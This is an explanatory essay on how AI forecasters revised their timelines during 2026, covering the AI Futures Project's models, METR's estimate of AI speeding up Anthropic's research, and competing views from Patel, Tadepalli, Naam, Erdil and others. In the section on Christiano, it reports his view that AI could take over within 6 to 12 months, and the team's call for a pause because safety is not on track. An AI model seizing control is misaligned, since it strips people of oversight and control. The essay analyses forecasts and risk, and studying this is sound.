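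The findings also come from a company with enormous computing power. A small team looking for a simple learning method could use commercial AI to write code and analyse results, and might get a similar labour uplift. In Cotra's model, a tenfold uplift makes software progress about 3.2 times as fast even if the team gets no more chips. But commercial models are weaker than the ones Anthropic uses internally, and AI may help less with finding an unfamiliar method than with improving a familiar one. Any such help would let the team find its method sooner, but we still wouldn't know how quickly the resulting system would improve.

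## 2026: how forecasters changed their dates

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026, each time to earlier dates. The biggest revision came on 10 November, five days after METR published its findings about Anthropic. Other forecasters studied the same findings and reached very different conclusions.

### AI 2027 after its first year

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the AI 2027 story's predictions for 2025 with what had happened (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). For each numerical prediction, they compared the actual pace of progress with the pace in the story. Overall, they estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as in the story.

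| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| An AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The programming score started at 72% and rose by only 2.5 of the 13 points predicted, while revenue grew slightly faster than in the story. METR's time horizon grew at almost exactly the pace of a typical run of the 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve that the team had published by mistake. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have given an overall figure of 75%.

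In the story, superintelligence arrives about 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would arrive after 49 months, in about May 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the end of takeoff to mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. But revenue and benchmark scores are only loosely connected to a takeoff, which depends mainly on how much AI speeds up research. That measure was behind schedule in February, mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. By July, newer data had raised the overall pace to about 75%.

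Most forecasters had made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored a wider range of forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts also expected progress to be slower than it was, and company leaders expected it to be slightly faster. A good rule would have been to expect whatever the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

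### The revisions of April and August

In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had been extrapolating METR's time horizons, and according to the *Q1 2026 timelines update*, new models were improving faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened it to 4.5. After being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

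In a rough calculation with steady doublings, ten doublings take 55 months at the old rate and 40 at the new one, a saving of 15 months. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, which saves another six months. The faster rate came mainly from measurements, while the lower requirement was a judgement about one model.

By August the team wanted a method that depended less on guesses about the required time horizon and the shape of the trend. Its new favourite measure was coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* tracks the uplift minus 1 and assumes that this quantity doubles at regular intervals. The time left is then

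doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)].

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. That requires log₂ 19 (about 4.2) doublings, which take 21 months. The table shows the effect of changing one estimate at a time.

| Estimates | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April | September 2027 |
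| Uplift now is 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

Raising the target from 20 to 32 delays the date by only four months, so the method solves the problem of the unknown target. But the forecast then depends on how much AI helps today, which is also hard to measure.

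The team added a third method based on revenue. The leading company's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a forecaster can guess how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring in and estimate when AI will be capable enough to earn that much. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave similar dates. Their agreement is only modest support for those dates, because the same person guessed the settings for all three methods, and the team admitted it might have favoured settings that confirmed its existing views.

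The resulting medians, according to the August update, were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for their colleague Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Kokotajlo and Lifland had medians only about two years apart, but they disagreed far more about how late an Automated Coder might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of one by April 2030, while Lifland did not reach 90% until October 2070.

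The team also slowed takeoff in the model by including the time it takes to train a new AI with a better method before that method is of any use. Halstead went further and assumed that unknown delays would stretch takeoff to at least six months in a quarter of simulations. The team also decided that all its forecasts would assume progress as fast as technically feasible. Until then, some members had assumed this while the written documentation implied the opposite, so different assumptions about government action may explain part of the difference between earlier forecasts.

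### November: a result with a chance of less than 4%

METR's findings implied that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. In *AI 2027*, a speed-up this large comes five months later. Even in Kokotajlo's model, the team's most aggressive, the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

A forecaster who sees such an unlikely result can keep the model and ask which of its possible histories still fit, or conclude that something is wrong with the model. Lifland and colleagues did some of each. They began by filtering the simulations:

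1. Run the model many times, each time with different plausible settings.
2. Keep only the histories in which AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast in November 2026.
3. See when the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives in the histories that remain.

The median date was February 2027, three months away. This method is a practical form of Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of explanations that predicted an observation well and lowers that of the rest.

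The surviving histories were unusual in that, in the median one, AI was already as good as the median human researcher at choosing experiments in September 2026. To see why that leads to such an early date, suppose AI's research taste improves by three standard deviations in a year of progress at the 2025 pace, and the best researchers are three standard deviations better than the median. At twice the 2025 pace, an AI that starts at the median catches up with the best in six months, around March 2027. If it starts two standard deviations lower, it needs ten months, until about July.

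The dates became later when the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. With both requirements, AI's contribution would have risen from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every 3.3 months. This growth is very fast, but slower than in most of the histories that passed the first filter.

Filtering on a speed-up of 1.7 also takes METR's estimate largely at face value. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster gives a real speed-up of this size a 4% chance, and an investigation would detect it 80% of the time if it existed. If investigators would also report such a speed-up 10% of the time when the true figure was much smaller, their report should raise the forecaster's probability only to 25%. If that error rate were 2%, the probability should rise to a little over 60%. Some doubt is reasonable because METR itself would not have been surprised by a much smaller speed-up.

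The team therefore compared the filtered model with simpler methods.

| Method | SAR arrives | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | February 2027 | AI speeds up research more and more |
| Research taste | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continues but does not increase |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | During 2027 | Better software alone sets off an explosion |
| Uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 | Each point adds more speed than the last |
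| Share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 | The trend continues |
| Labour uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 | Uplift grows exponentially |

All but one of these dates fall in 2027. But most of the methods rely on about a year of data from one company, Anthropic. If that year was unusually good, or if Anthropic's staff exaggerate how much AI helps, several of the dates would be wrong at once.

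The team did not firmly conclude why events had differed so much from its model's predictions. It considered wrong settings and missing features, and one of its leading explanations involved coding ability close to the Automated Coder level. Research taste is another plausible explanation. The August update had already mentioned preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers, but the team's model did not use research taste to predict when coding would be automated.

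Every member of the team forecast that an SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The team nevertheless called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, arguing that companies are not on track to make an SAR safe.

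Even if an SAR arrives in 2027, people will have done much of the work leading up to it, and it will still need a leading company's chips. The forecast therefore has little bearing on when somebody might find a much simpler learning method like the one Byrnes expects.

### Mathematics as a preview of AI research

Dwarkesh Patel, who in 2025 recommended Byrnes's writing on the limits of language models, also changed his forecast in November. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

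METR's findings were part of the reason, along with OpenAI's figures on how much its researchers use AI. The tenth who used it most went from about $1,000 of AI a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. But progress in mathematics impressed Patel most. In 2023, language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve any problems from school competitions, and in 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By October 2026, an OpenAI model had solved in 88 hours one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize.

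Toby Ord had objected that although AI was learning to prove things, there was very little evidence that it could ask powerful questions or discover deep new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. Patel also thinks those abilities matter less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and a proof is often valuable because of the ideas it produces. An AI company mainly wants a method that trains a better model, whether or not anyone understands why it works.

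Patel's example is the transformer, published in 2017. Many researchers had already seen that attention, its central technique, helped networks pass information across long sequences. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, an AI that is very persistent and good at connecting known ideas could make advances of that size.

This is a good answer to the claim that AI research always needs deep new concepts, but testing an idea is much harder in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can check a proof without an experiment. Testing an idea for training a model may take weeks on thousands of chips, and the idea may work in a small model but not in a large one. The mathematical results therefore show how good AI has become at finding solutions, but they are weaker evidence about how quickly a company could test ideas in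 AI research.

Software shows a similar gap between work that is easy to check and work that isn't. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that AI's time horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check as on METR's tasks. The author had expected it to be about four times as long, and now expects faster progress in 2026. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the time horizon is only a half to a third as long as on METR's. Together, these estimates mean that AI's time horizon is 40 to 60 times as long on easily checked tasks as on those company tasks.

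### Christiano and Mowshowitz

Paul Christiano, who had argued since 2018 that takeoff would be gradual, also responded to METR's report much more urgently. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano now thinks AI is on track for very rapid progress, could take over within 6 to 12 months, and should be paused until alignment and security are much better.

Christiano may still expect gradual progress. In 2021 he expected the first doubling of research speed to be followed by a second in perhaps six months and a third three months later. If METR's twofold speed-up was the first, research would be going eight times as fast by about August 2027. Even smooth progress could therefore leave people less than a year to respond.

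Mowshowitz thought the updates were in the right direction but worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility. Mowshowitz put the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz considered a plan bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when nothing dramatic happens in 2027.

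Mowshowitz also asked why so many people were surprised, noting that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up alongside Claude Opus 5.5. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anyone who made a huge revision in November had probably given too little weight to what the companies were already reporting.

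The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier three times in a row, which is weak evidence that the team reacts too slowly. Forecasters who expect their next revision to go in the same direction as the last should move their dates straight away, so a run of revisions in one direction can be a sign of slow reaction. But even if each revision were equally likely to go either way, three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time, and the team's dates had moved later during 2025.

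### Tadepalli, Naam and Erdil

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings, then became less comfortable with them. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that even a large speed-up at Anthropic is evidence only about the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take decades often think that an AI excellent at AI research would still have to gather data slowly in other fields. METR did not study this data gathering, so its findings are no reason for them to change their minds about it.

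Tadepalli also doubts that AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers nearly as much as they think. In a model by Greenblatt, making every researcher seven times as fast is about as useful as having 50 times as many. If AI sped them up that much, Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI, and Tadepalli suspects that its staff would disagree.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff or 30% of its computing power. Tadepalli calculates that this implies researchers work about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. This question is much better than asking people how many times faster AI makes them, because they have to think about what they would lose. But GPT-5.2 was already useful, so the benefit compared with having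 no AI must be larger. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

The technologist and writer Ramez Naam has a more general objection. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he estimated in September that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. In terms of Yudkowsky's reactor, k would be between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.2, an improvement of one unit leads to another 0.2 units, then 0.04, and so on, for a total that never exceeds 1.25. Naam still expects very fast progress compared with other technologies. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

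METR's report weakened one part of Naam's case, that nobody could see progress accelerating. In November, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google to compare the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time with the lengths forecasters would expect. Estimates that extend METR's trend were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The original *AI 2027* figures were more than 110 times too long for both.

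A gap of 33 times is about five doublings, so if time horizons on real work double every four months, they will reach the forecast level about 20 months late. The gap matters much more if it keeps growing, as Naam found it did at OpenAI between June and October. Its size is still uncertain. Redwood Research put a similar gap at only two or three times and saw no sign of rapid growth, but it used a 50% success rate and compared real work with METR's own tasks instead of an extended trend.

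Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait, with a median of 2040 for full automation. But in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel released in late November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Someone with this view could agree that governments should prepare for an explosion while thinking one unlikely.

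### What AI researchers said before the METR report

Researchers in the field had disagreed in similar ways a year earlier. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (March 2026). Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first helps with programming, then handles parts of a research project, and finally does the whole project. They agreed much less about when this would happen and how fast progress would be afterwards. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

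Company researchers see unreleased models, which may explain some of the difference, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans. The interviews can't show which matters more. They also can't show what most researchers think, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the team had sought out several of them because they had written about self-improvement. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release AI capable of research, half thought companies would keep it internal. If they do, outsiders will have even less evidence to settle these disagreements.

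### Why the dates differ

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Possible within 6 to 12 months |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

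Some of these forecasts are compatible because they are about different milestones. An SAR could arrive in 2027 and full automation in 2040 if the rest of the economy proved much harder to automate than AI research. If a company let AI do all its research for several months and progress didn't slow, that would show that an SAR exists. Erdil's date should move much earlier only if the same AI then quickly learned other kinds of work.

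Forecasters also disagree about the start date. METR's estimate for November and the team's figure for May imply that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was doubling every 3.3 months. If that continued, AI would be making progress about 3.5 times as fast by May 2027. If a new investigation found a figure near 3.5, that would be strong evidence against Naam and Tadepalli. If it found that the figure was still about 1.7, an SAR in 2027 would look much less likely.

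Forecasters who agree on when takeoff starts can still disagree on how long it will last. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) changes the AI Futures Project's model so that AI improves more slowly at judging whether a good test result will be useful in practice. TED-AI arrives in June 2027 if this judgement improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, and in February 2029 if it improves by 0.5. The best evidence for either date would come from tasks that are hard to check, such as designing tests of AI ability. METR's researchers considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. A short takeoff would become more plausible if AI began to produce good ones soon after it mastered coding, and the later date would become more plausible if AI kept failing at this while it beat people at every task with a clear score.

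Deliberate slowdowns also cause confusion, because the AI Futures Project's dates apply only if nobody substantially slows development. A pause in 2027 would leave those dates untested, even if no SAR arrived. A forecaster who predicts what will actually happen, however, should move to later dates as soon as a binding pause looks likely. If 2027 passes with no slowdown and no SAR, the project's central forecast will have been wrong.

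The remaining disagreement is about how far to trust evidence that outsiders can't see. Anthropic removed much of what METR found most informative, and Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. Tadepalli gives more weight to public evidence, such as the recent success of Google DeepMind's Gemini models. DeepMind seemed to have weaker internal AI than Anthropic and OpenAI, yet its public models largely caught up, which would be surprising if AI's help with research were already decisive. A second team could test both views if it had the same access to OpenAI or Google that METR had to Anthropic. If it also found that AI had nearly doubled the pace, the hidden evidence would deserve more trust. A speed-up of only 10% or 20% would suggest that Anthropic was unusual or that METR had overestimated the effect.
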